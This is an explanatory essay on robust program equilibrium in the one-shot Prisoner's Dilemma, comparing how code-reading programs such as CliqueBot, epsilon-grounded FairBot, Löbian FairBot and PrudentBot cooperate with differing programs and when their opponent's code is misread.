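# Two kinds of robustness in program equilibrium: cooperating with different programs and cooperating despite misreading them

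## What is a program game, and what are the two meanings of "robust" in it?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other player's program as input and then chooses an action for the player. Game theorists and computer scientists study these games because they allow outcomes that self-interested players cannot otherwise sustain, especially cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Most of the work since 2004 has tried to make that cooperation "robust", which can mean either that it extends to programs that differ from one another or that it survives when one program misreads another.

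### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this kind in 1950 as part of the RAND Corporation's research on game theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Albert Tucker added the name and the story about prison sentences, to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists. A simpler version needs no prisoners. Each of two players either gives the other player 3 (cooperates) or takes 1 for himself (defects), and each cares only about his own total. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses the payoffs that result, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

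| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better by 1 in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for player 2. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

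Dominance is the strongest argument for defecting, but Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) lists two more. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only his own. Defection also has the better worst case, since it guarantees a payoff of at least 1, while cooperation may yield nothing.

Playing the game repeatedly can change this, because a player can then reward or punish what the other did before. In a single round, cooperation would need some other basis, such as similarity between the players. Anatol Rapoport suggested in 1966 that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, so each should choose the action that is better when both choose it, which is cooperation. Howard found this argument unusual and wanted to avoid debating free will and backwards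 causation. He replaced the players with programs, since whether two programs are the same is a matter of fact. He took the idea that players might recognise each other's type from Ken Binmore, who had imagined players carrying their Gödel numbers (numerical codes for their programs) on their foreheads.

### Programs in place of actions

Let p₁ and p₂ be the programs that the two players submit, and write p₁(p₂) for the action that p₁ outputs when given p₂ as input. The players' actions are then p₁(p₂) and p₂(p₁), and the payoffs come from the table as before. Every program has to produce an action, so the game needs a rule for programs that run forever. Oesterheld suggests, for example, counting them as defecting.

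The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. If players could submit only these two, the program game would be the Prisoner's Dilemma. But other programs can make their action depend on the code they read. The dominance argument compares player 1's two actions while holding player 2's action fixed. In a program game, player 1 cannot hold it fixed, because changing p₁ changes p₂'s input, and p₂'s action may change in response.

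*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) calls a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player gains by submitting a different one. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. Two DefectBots form one, since no program can earn more than 1 against DefectBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that any equilibrium of the original game in which the players choose definite actions is also an equilibrium between programs that always take those actions. Access to code therefore adds other equilibria but does not remove mutual defection.

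### CliqueBot

The best-known cooperative program fits in four lines:

```
if the opponent's code is identical to my code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

When both players submit CliqueBot, each program compares the two texts, finds them identical and cooperates, so both players get 3. If either player submits a different program instead, the other player's CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then gets 0 if the new program cooperates and 1 if it defects. Both are less than 3, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

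Howard showed how a program can recognise a copy of itself without storing a complete copy to compare with. The program stores its own instructions as data, then checks that the opponent's text consists of those instructions followed by the same data. He printed a working version in 37 lines of BASIC. He also imagined a tournament in which five copies of this program and five unconditional defectors each play everyone else once, with payoffs slightly different from those above (mutual cooperation is worth 2). The self-recognising programs finish with 13 points each and the defectors with 9.

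Several people found this program independently. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper, which Howard discovered only just before his own article went to print. Ariel Rubinstein presented the idea in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, and Tennenholtz presented it again in 2004, starting from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues named the program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) because it cooperates only with the "clique" of programs identical to itself.

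Rubinstein and Tennenholtz also showed what the trick can achieve in other games. According to Tennenholtz's folk theorem, program equilibria can produce exactly the payoffs that the players could obtain by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, and that give each player at least what he can secure when all the others try to minimise his payoff. The proof uses elaborate CliqueBots, which play an assigned part if everyone has submitted the same text and otherwise punish whoever submitted a different one.

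Not all of these equilibria are attractive. Oesterheld gave Filan an example in February 2026 in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. One player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first gets 1.8 and the second 3.4. The first player still has no reason to switch programs, because the second would certainly defect against any other program, and the first would then earn at most 1.

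### One extra space

CliqueBot's weakness is in its first line. Suppose two people submit it, but one of them types an extra space. The programs still embody the same idea, but each detects that their texts differ, so both defect and both players get 1. Cooperation also fails in a variant Oesterheld mentioned in the same conversation, where one author writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if they are different, defect, else cooperate".

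Howard had already pointed out in 1988 that a few extra spaces split a population of cooperators into types that cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. He called cooperating more widely without inviting exploitation "a genuine problem", and suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that programs could differ in everything else. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* generalised Howard's program to recognise similar programs as well as copies. Barasz and colleagues considered giving the program a list of approved partners, but rejected the idea because someone outside the program would have to do all the reasoning about which programs belong on the list.

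How much this matters depends on whether the players can talk. If they can, one player can tell the other which text he will submit and ask him to submit the same one. Oesterheld is concerned with people who write their programs separately, perhaps years apart and for far more complicated situations. Their programs would be very unlikely to match exactly. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), which gave the topic its usual name, describes the copy-checking equilibrium as "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice".

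### Two properties

One remedy for the extra-space problem is diversity tolerance, which means cooperating with cooperative programs that are not copies of oneself when all programs are read correctly. Suppose Anna and Ben write their programs without speaking. Anna submits an ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the result. Ben submits a Löbian FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. The programs work on different principles, but Oesterheld proved in his 2022 note that they cooperate when each receives the other's exact text, and that the pair is an equilibrium. CliqueBot would have defected against either.

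This is what "robust" means in the title of the paper by Barasz and colleagues. They define robust cooperation as cooperation that "does not require exact equality of the agents' source code". They distinguish this from being unexploitable, which means never cooperating with an opponent that defects. CliqueBot is unexploitable but not robust in this sense.

A program has misreading tolerance if cooperation remains both frequent and in equilibrium when a program may be misread as a different one. This time Anna and Ben do coordinate and submit identical CliqueBots, but a fault changes one character of Ben's text on its way to Anna's program. Anna's program compares the corrupted text with its own, finds a difference and defects. Ben's program reads Anna's correctly and cooperates, so Anna gets 4 and Ben gets 0.

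Here only one program has the wrong input, so it defects while the other cooperates, and the cooperating program's author gets the worst payoff in the table. The extra space did that author less harm, because the texts differed, both programs detected the difference and defected, and each player got the payoff of mutual defection.

The definition requires both frequent cooperation and equilibrium because either is easy to achieve alone. Two CooperateBots cooperate however badly they misread each other, since they ignore what they read, but they are not in equilibrium because either author could switch to DefectBot and get 4 instead of 3. Two DefectBots are in equilibrium under any amount of misreading, but they never cooperate. To achieve both, a program has to respond to what it reads even though the reading may be wrong.

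The standard theory does not model misreading. In the expression p₁(p₂), player 1's program takes player 2's actual program as input, and there is no separate term for what player 1's program perceives. Duclaux and colleagues call it a strong assumption that each program receives the opponent's exact program, and they point out that players in most practical settings have only partial access to one another. Oesterheld also told Filan that he would not usually expect a player to see the opponent's full source code. A theorem about program equilibrium may therefore fully establish diversity tolerance without showing that cooperation survives misreading.

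### Why the two share a word

In the February 2026 conversation, Oesterheld said that robust program equilibrium "is not actually a solution concept". A solution concept is a formal criterion that determines, for any game, which combinations of strategies count as solutions. Examples are Nash equilibrium and trembling-hand equilibrium, which tests strategies against small chances that a player takes the wrong action by mistake. "Robust program equilibrium" has no such criterion. Oesterheld described it as an intuition that many people find compelling, and recalled that this seemed strange to a game theorist who came to the poster for *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, at the AI conference AAAI.

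The intuition is hard to make precise. Oesterheld's rough version is that a small, harmless change to one program should not destroy cooperation, but he does not know which changes should count as harmless. For example, if a program cooperates 95% of the time instead of always, it is unclear whether its partner should forgive the missing 5% or punish it. Another approach is to require that a program respond only to its opponent's behaviour, not to how that opponent is written. Filan noticed a problem with this approach. The two versions of CliqueBot with their clauses in opposite order look like the same program written in two ways, but when the opponent is the first version, the first cooperates and the second defects. A rule based only on behaviour therefore does not automatically treat them as the same.

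"Robust" has no fixed definition, so writers can use it for whatever kind of sturdiness they have in mind, which is how two properties came to share the word. Duclaux and colleagues even write of cooperation that is robust to unilateral deviations, which just means that the pair of programs is in equilibrium.

The shared word can also lead readers to infer one property from the other. A program with diversity tolerance cooperates with many programs that differ from itself, and a corrupted copy of a cooperative program differs from the original. Does diversity tolerance therefore imply misreading tolerance?

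## How do programs cooperate with programs unlike themselves?

CliqueBot lacks diversity tolerance because it compares texts. A looser test, such as checking whether the opponent's code contains a particular word, would accept more programs, but a defector can easily pass it. Oesterheld told Filan about an early programming tournament in which many entries used such tests. As Oesterheld remembered it, the winning program contained the right words and defected anyway.

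A better test is based on what the opponent will do. A program can find this out by running the opponent's program or by proving something about it.

### Running the opponent's program

The simplest way to use simulation is to run the opponent's program with one's own code as input and copy its action. This naive simulator cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. It would also work well if the players moved in turn. If Anna submits the naive simulator first and Ben then chooses his program, Ben gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates.

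When Anna and Ben both submit this program, Anna's runs Ben's, which runs Anna's, and so on forever, so neither outputs an action. If the rules count a program that never halts as defecting, both players get 1.

The ε-grounded FairBot, which Oesterheld introduced in *Robust program equilibrium*, adds a way out:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the opponent's program against this program
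    do whatever it did
```

Suppose Anna and Ben both submit this program with ε = 0.05. Anna's program cooperates at once with probability 5% and otherwise runs Ben's program, which does the same with Anna's. The resulting chain has exactly k nested runs with probability (1 − ε)ᵏε, and its average length is (1 − ε)/ε = 0.95/0.05 = 19 runs. Only about 0.6% of chains exceed 100 runs, and the probability that a chain goes on forever is zero.

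A chain can end only when some run cooperates outright. The run that started that one copies its action, and so on back to Anna's actual program, so Anna's program cooperates for certain, and so does Ben's. ε determines how long this takes, but not the result.

For the same reason, Anna and Ben don't need to choose the same ε. Different values change where a chain is likely to end, but it still ends in cooperation. Oesterheld notes that only one of the two values needs to be above zero, so an ε-grounded FairBot can cooperate even with the naive simulator, which is the same program with ε = 0.

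### Why neither player gains by switching

Suppose Ben replaces his program with one that cooperates with probability q when it faces Anna's. Anna's program runs Ben's new program on the same input that it receives in the real game, so the simulated run also cooperates with probability q, though it draws its own random numbers. Anna's program therefore cooperates with probability

ε + (1 − ε)q.

In the running game, Ben gets 3 if Anna's program cooperates and a further 1 if his own program defects. His expected payoff is

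3[ε + (1 − ε)q] + (1 − q) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

If ε is below 2/3, this rises with q, so Ben does best by cooperating for certain, which gives him 3. If ε is exactly 2/3, he gets 3 whatever he does, so he has no reason to switch. If ε is above 2/3, Anna's program cooperates unconditionally so often that Ben does better by defecting. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore in equilibrium as long as neither ε exceeds 2/3 and at least one is positive.

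Within that range, a small ε makes the programs slow and a large ε makes them generous to defectors. The formulas above give these values:

| ε | Average nested runs when two such programs meet | DefectBot's payoff against the program | The program's payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
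| 2/3 | 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.33 |

The ε-grounded FairBot is therefore slightly exploitable, which CliqueBot is not.

Filan objected that the long chains are wasteful, since the programs gain nothing from calling each other until the ε clause takes effect. Oesterheld agreed and suggested that a compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions, could recognise the pattern and skip the calls. It would draw the chain's length at random and work out the final action directly. For two ε-grounded FairBots, it could simply conclude that both cooperate.

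### Tit for tat in a single round

The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The run that ends the chain is like the first round, because it has no earlier move to copy. Each run that copies is like a later round, and the action in the real game is like the move in the final round.

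*Robust program equilibrium* turns this similarity into a general method for two-player games. The method starts from a repeated-game strategy that responds only to the opponent's last move. The corresponding program makes the strategy's opening move with probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and responds to the result as the strategy would. Oesterheld proved that such programs inherit properties of the strategies they come from.

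One inherited property is exploitability, or how much more an opponent can earn than the player using the strategy. Against a constant defector, tit for tat loses 4 to 0 in the first round and then draws every round. The ε-grounded FairBot loses 4 to 0 with probability ε and otherwise draws, so at ε = 0.05 it falls behind by 0.2 on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* extends the correspondence to programs that share a source of random numbers. If all players but one submit such programs, everyone's payoffs match those of the corresponding repeated-game strategies, up to a factor of ε.

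The original method supports only a narrow range of strategies, because the program usually has only one of its opponent's actions to respond to. Filan gave the example of "win-stay, lose-switch", a strategy that repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected. This strategy needs a record of the program's own last move, which the original method doesn't provide.

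Running more simulations can keep a program from halting. Filan noted that a program which checks two things about its opponent sets off a tree of runs that grows exponentially. If ε is 0.05 and every run that doesn't cooperate outright starts two more, the runs multiply faster than the ε clause can end them, and the whole process halts with probability only ε/(1 − ε), or about 5%.

### Proving that the opponent cooperates

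The Löbian FairBot never runs its opponent. It works like this:

```
if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with this program:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs because one can encode a program's text as a number. Barasz and colleagues published the program in 2014 and credit Vladimir Slepnev with discovering that it cooperates with itself. If PA proves only true statements, the program never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so no opponent can earn more than 3 against it.

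Two Löbian FairBots cooperate with each other, by a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. This is harder to see from the code, because each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with that rule.

Let P be any statement of arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA also proves P. With □P as shorthand for "P is provable in PA" and ⊢ for "proves", this becomes:

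if PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P.

The condition is not trivial, even if we trust PA, because PA cannot generally prove that its own proofs are reliable. For example, let P be the false statement 0 = 1. Then "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. If PA proved this claim, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

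Now let P be "the Löbian FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself".

1. If P is provable, the program finds the proof and cooperates, which makes P true.
2. PA can prove step 1, because it follows from the program's code.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
4. Both programs find a proof of P, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem explains why the programs don't get stuck. It uses a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. PA can then prove both L and that L is provable, and from these it can prove P. By the condition of the theorem, a provable P is true. So if L is provable, then P is true. This is what L states, so the argument has proved L. Since L is provable, P follows. The argument never traces one program's search into the other's and back again.

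### Different texts and different axioms

Two copies of one program are an easy case that CliqueBot can also handle, so Barasz and colleagues gave a second proof, which treats the two programs as distinct. Let A be "Anna's program cooperates with Ben's" and B be "Ben's program cooperates with Anna's". If A is provable, Ben's program cooperates, so B is true. If B is provable, Anna's program cooperates, so A is true. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable.

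This argument depends only on what each program searches for, so Anna and Ben can use different programming languages, spacing and ways of encoding programs as numbers. They can even use different axioms, including axioms that contradict each other, as long as both sets can prove everything provable in some common system that is strong enough for the argument.

Barasz and colleagues then defined a wider class of programs called modal agents. A modal agent bases its decision only on what it can prove about how its opponent acts towards it or towards certain simpler programs. They showed that a modal agent treats two opponents alike whenever PA proves that they behave alike against every program. CliqueBot, which rejects reworded copies of itself, is therefore not a modal agent.

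The outcome depends heavily on what the program tries to prove. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are just two labels in the proof above. Swapping them gives a program that defects if it finds a proof that the opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. By the same reasoning, two copies of this program prove each other's defection, and both defect. Filan compared the proofs to self-fulfilling prophecies and said that one wants to set up the good kind.

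### Searches with a limit

No algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether a proof of it exists. The Löbian FairBot described above is therefore a logical definition, not something a computer could run. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studied a version that checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. Later work calls it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

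Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies of this program do. All of them either answered wrongly or gave an invalid argument for the right answer. The usual mistake was to expect each search to wait for the other until both reached the limit.

The two copies cooperate if k is large enough. Critch proved this with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a length limit that grows with k. Suppose the proof system can show, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

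Critch expects that for realistic proof systems, "fast enough" means only faster than the logarithm of k. The proof that the programs need covers the search in general, without listing the proofs they might search through. It includes k only as a written number, and the number of digits in k grows with the logarithm of k. Once k is large, the proof fits easily within the limit.

The programs can also have different limits. Critch defined a broad class of "fair" programs, which cooperate whenever there is a sufficiently short proof that the opponent cooperates. A program in this class has to allow longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. Any two such programs cooperate with each other when both limits exceed a threshold, which can differ from pair to pair. So Anna could set a limit of one billion characters and Ben ten billion, and their programs would cooperate if both numbers were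 above the threshold for that pair.

Nobody learns what these programs would do by running the proof search, because there are far too many possible proofs to check, though the number is finite. Duclaux and colleagues call completing the search computationally impractical and instead prove how the programs behave. Oesterheld also doubted that one could prove things about many real programs. He and Filan both see the proofs as a model of well-founded beliefs players hold about each other, but Filan wasn't sure that anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs. The blog post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* favors simulation as more intuitive, because proving how an arbitrary program behaves is very hard, but it also lists long running times as a drawback.

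### When a simulator meets a prover

When Anna submits an ε-grounded FairBot and Ben a Löbian FairBot, the two programs cooperate even though one simulates and the other searches for proofs. Oesterheld proves this in his 2022 note, again using Löb's theorem.

Let P be "Anna's program cooperates with Ben's". If P is provable, Ben's program finds the proof and cooperates. If Ben's program cooperates, Anna's program does too, because it either cooperates outright or copies what Ben's program does. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can prove this implication from the texts of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Ben's program finds that proof and cooperates, so Anna's program cooperates too.

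Oesterheld explains that playing against an ε-grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy of oneself, because the FairBot nearly always does what its opponent does and cooperates the rest of the time.

PA deals with numbers, but Anna's program makes random choices, so Oesterheld treats the randomness as an extra input, an endless string of random bits. If ε is 1/2ⁿ, Anna's program cooperates outright when the first n bits are all zero. A proof about the program can then consider two cases, strings that begin with n zeros and strings that do not, without any general theory of probability.

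The note also covers CIMCIC, a program by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. It cooperates if it can prove "if this program cooperates, the opponent cooperates", which is weaker than "the opponent cooperates" and often easier to prove. When CIMCIC faces its own copy, the proof doesn't require Löb's theorem because the two halves of the conditional are the same statement. The theorem is also unnecessary when CIMCIC faces an ε-grounded FairBot, because the conditional follows directly from the opponent's code.

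### PrudentBot and the cost of cooperating with everyone

The ε-grounded FairBot and the Löbian FairBot both cooperate with CooperateBot. Each gets 3 but could get 4 by defecting, because CooperateBot always cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault. Their example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting others. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus acts as CooperateBot. Nobody thinks the patient should go out and spread the virus in return for its not mutating. Many things in the world resemble CooperateBot, and a program that cooperates with all of them wastes a lot.

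Oesterheld was less certain when he discussed the issue with Filan. An opponent who understands program games might have a reason to submit CooperateBot. For example, the opponent might choose at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that exploits CooperateBot would then face defection whenever the opponent had picked the other program. How to treat CooperateBot therefore depends on how one thinks it came to be submitted.

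Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit CooperateBot while still cooperating with the Löbian FairBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if it proves that the opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with DefectBot. The Löbian FairBot and a copy of PrudentBot meet both conditions.

The test with DefectBot requires a stronger proof system than PA. The Löbian FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so we can only show that the Löbian FairBot defects by assuming that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot runs this test in PA+1, which is PA with its consistency added as an axiom.

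PrudentBot would not work if it left out DefectBot and looked only at how the opponent treats PrudentBot itself. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a modal agent considers only the opponent's behaviour towards itself and provably cooperates with the Löbian FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot. In both cases the agent has the same evidence, a proof that the opponent cooperates.

The original PrudentBot defects against the ε-grounded FairBot because it requires a proof that its opponent is certain to defect against DefectBot. No correct proof can show this, since the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, a threshold the programmer chooses. The ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, so θ must be no greater than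 1 − ε for the two programs to cooperate.

When ε = 0.05, a threshold of 0.95 is low enough for PrudentBot to cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot. With a threshold of 0.99, PrudentBot would defect and the ε-grounded FairBot would cooperate only 5% of the time, so PrudentBot's author would get 1.15 and FairBot's would get 0.95. In this case, one author had to anticipate the other's design for the programs to be compatible.

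With that change, any two of the Löbian FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot are certain to cooperate. Every such pair is an equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3, because no program can earn more than 3 against any of the four.

### Where diversity tolerance stops

All four of these programs come from a small research community and have the same purpose. Duclaux and colleagues (November 2026) examined a more varied collection of eight programs and worked out what each does against each of the others, with proofs checked by the proof assistant Lean. DupocBot's results, for any sufficiently large limit on proof length, are as follows:

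| Opponent | When the opponent cooperates | DupocBot's action | Opponent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| TitForTatBot | If the other program cooperates with CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| DupocBot | If it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| DefectBot | Never | Defect | Defect |
| OBot | If the other program cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | Defect | Defect |
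| DBot | Unless the other program cooperates with DefectBot | Defect* | Cooperate |
| EBot | If the other program defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot or with EBot | Defect* | Cooperate |
| CupodBot | Unless it finds a proof that the other program defects against it | Defect | Cooperate |

DupocBot reaches mutual cooperation with three of the eight programs, one of which is itself. It defects against three others that cooperate with it.

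The two results with an asterisk depend on an assumption about proof length. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot, and DupocBot defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that DBot cooperates, DupocBot would need to prove that its own search against DefectBot fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the same length limit. Duclaux and colleagues assume by default that it doesn't, but they also repeat their analysis assuming it does. If the proofs do fit, DupocBot cooperates with both DBot and EBot, which raises its cases of mutual cooperation from three to five.

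The result against CupodBot doesn't depend on this convention. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") is DupocBot with the two actions swapped, and Critch, Dennis and Russell had posed the outcome when they meet as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so a program and its swapped version always take opposite actions against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. In the running game, DupocBot gets 4 and CupodBot gets 0.

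CupodBot cooperates here because its search finds nothing, but DupocBot finds no proof of that within its limit, so it defects. The ε-grounded FairBot would find it easier to cooperate with CupodBot. It cooperates with probability at least ε, so there is no correct proof that it defects for certain. If CupodBot searches for such a proof, it therefore cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot copies it. Whether a program accepts a partner thus depends on the program's method as well as on the partner.

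Arguably, DupocBot has done nothing wrong, since its author gets the highest payoff in the game. CupodBot's author could raise his payoff from 0 to 3 by submitting DupocBot instead. But DupocBot cooperates only with partners whose cooperation it can verify.

Longer proofs and stronger axioms would help only up to a point. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of FairBot variants that rely on increasingly strong consistency assumptions. They report that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will cooperate with none of the variants beyond some point in the series, though they omit the proof because of its length.

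### A partner who defects 5% more

The programs so far have been reliably cooperative towards partners they accept. A partner might also cooperate most of the time but not always. Suppose Anna submits an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05, while Ben submits a version that defects outright 5% of the time and otherwise works exactly like hers. Let x be the probability that Anna's program cooperates and y the probability that Ben's does. Then

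x = 0.05 + 0.95y
y = 0.95(0.05 + 0.95x).

The solution is x ≈ 0.67 and y ≈ 0.65. A 5% chance of defection in Ben's program reduces cooperation from 100% to about two-thirds on both sides. Anna's expected payoff falls from 3 to about 2.28 and Ben's to about 2.35.

The effect is so large because the programs copy each other's defections. A chain of simulations now ends at the first outright cooperation or defection. Each program has about a 5% chance per run of ending the chain by cooperating, but only Ben's can end it by defecting, so outright cooperation is about twice as likely to come first as outright defection.

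A smaller ε reduces cooperation, because it makes the chains longer and gives Ben's program more opportunities to defect. If both programs use ε = 0.01 and Ben's again defects outright 5% of the time, Anna's cooperates only 28% of the time and Ben's 27%. With ε = 0.20, the figures are 90% and 87%.

Much also depends on how Ben's program is built. If it ignored Anna's code and cooperated 95% of the time, her program would cooperate with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or about 95%. A Löbian FairBot would always defect against either of Ben's programs, because it requires a proof that the other program cooperates for certain, and no such proof would exist.

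Oesterheld raised this problem with Filan by asking, about a partner who defects 5% more, "how much should you punish me for that?" In the running game, the equilibrium condition sets a minimum punishment. Each percentage point of defection raises Ben's payoff by 0.01, and each percentage point by which Anna's program reduces its cooperation lowers it by 0.03. Anna's program therefore has to reduce its cooperation by at least a third of a point for every point that Ben's program defects. At ε = 2/3 the reduction is exactly a third of a point, and at ε = 0.05 it is 0.95 points, nearly three times the minimum needed for deterrence. The condition doesn't determine how far above the minimum a program should go. Oesterheld thinks the answer probably depends a lot on the game.

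All of these results assume that each program reads the other's code correctly. Barasz and colleagues single out the "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" as the most artificial part of their setup. An ε-grounded FairBot runs the code it receives, and a Löbian FairBot looks for proofs about that code. If the code differs from what the other player submitted, both base their action on the wrong program.

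## In what ways can a program be misperceived?

We can model misreading by letting the program that Anna's program perceives differ from the program p₂ that Ben submits. If the true program is p, a reader perceives program p̂ with probability R(p̂ | p). Anna's program then plays p₁(p̂) instead of p₁(p₂). Perfect reading is the special case where R(p | p) = 1 for every p.

The rule covers two kinds of failure. The text of Ben's program can change on its way to Anna's program, or it can arrive intact and Anna's program can be wrong about what Ben's does. Either way, her program responds to a program that Ben did not submit. Anna and Ben can also have different rules, for example if her program reads more accurately than his.

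### Correct and false acceptance

The perceived programs with which Anna's program cooperates form its acceptance set. Two probabilities describe how well the set works when readings can be wrong. The correct-acceptance rate a is the probability that her program cooperates with a partner of the intended cooperative kind. The false-acceptance rate f is the probability that it cooperates with a given deviating program. If c is the cooperative partner and d is the deviator, then

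a = the sum of R(p̂ | c) over all p̂ in the acceptance set
f = the sum of R(p̂ | d) over all p̂ in the acceptance set.

For example, suppose Anna's program mistakes Ben's cooperative program for DefectBot 10% of the time and mistakes DefectBot for the cooperative program 4% of the time. If it cooperates only when it perceives the cooperative program, then a = 0.90 and f = 0.04. If Anna's program acts randomly, we weight the probability of each perception by the probability that her program then cooperates. An ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 cooperates 5% of the time even when it perceives DefectBot, so the same misreadings give a = 0.905 and f = 0.088.

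Each deviating program has its own f, and Ben can pick the program with the highest f. An acceptance set that is too wide also raises f, even when every reading is perfect. If Anna's program accepts any code that contains the word "cooperate", a DefectBot with that word in a comment has f = 1. Anna then loses as much as she would if a transmission error had changed the text.

In the running game, the players' average payoffs depend only on how often each program cooperates, not on whether the two programs make their mistakes at the same time. This is because each player gets 3 if the other's program cooperates and a further 1 if his own defects. If both programs cooperate 90% of the time, both players average 3 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.8.

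### Kinds of error

| Error | Example | Effect on a | Effect on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless garbling | Ben's code arrives with a variable renamed, but does the same thing | Lowers it if Anna's program compares texts | None |
| Harmful garbling | "Cooperate" turns into "defect" in Ben's code, or the reverse | Lowers it if a cooperative program now seems to defect | Raises it if a defecting program now seems to cooperate |
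| Substitution | Anna's program receives the version Ben used last year | Lowers it if the old version defected | Raises it if the old version cooperated |
| Blank reading | The file arrives empty | Lowers it if Anna's program defects on a blank | Raises it if Anna's program cooperates on a blank |
| Deliberate disguise | Ben writes a defecting program that looks cooperative | None directly | Raises it |

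Whether garbling is harmless depends on the program. An extra space doesn't change what an ε-grounded FairBot does, but it does change which programs CliqueBot cooperates with.

Harmful garbling usually lowers a more than it raises f, because random damage is more likely to break a cooperative program than to create one. How much f rises depends on the acceptance set. If Anna's program accepts CooperateBot, changing one word in DefectBot can get it accepted. If her program accepts only an exact copy of itself, random damage would have to turn DefectBot into that entire text.

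Anna can choose whether blank readings lower a, raise f, or do some of each. Suppose 10% of readings are blank and the rest are perfect. If her program defects on a blank, a = 0.9 and f = 0. If it cooperates on a blank, a = 1 and f = 0.1. If it tosses a coin, a = 0.95 and f = 0.05. The difference between a and f is 0.9 in all three cases, because a blank is equally likely whatever Ben submitted. Anna has no such choice with false readings, because her program can't detect them.

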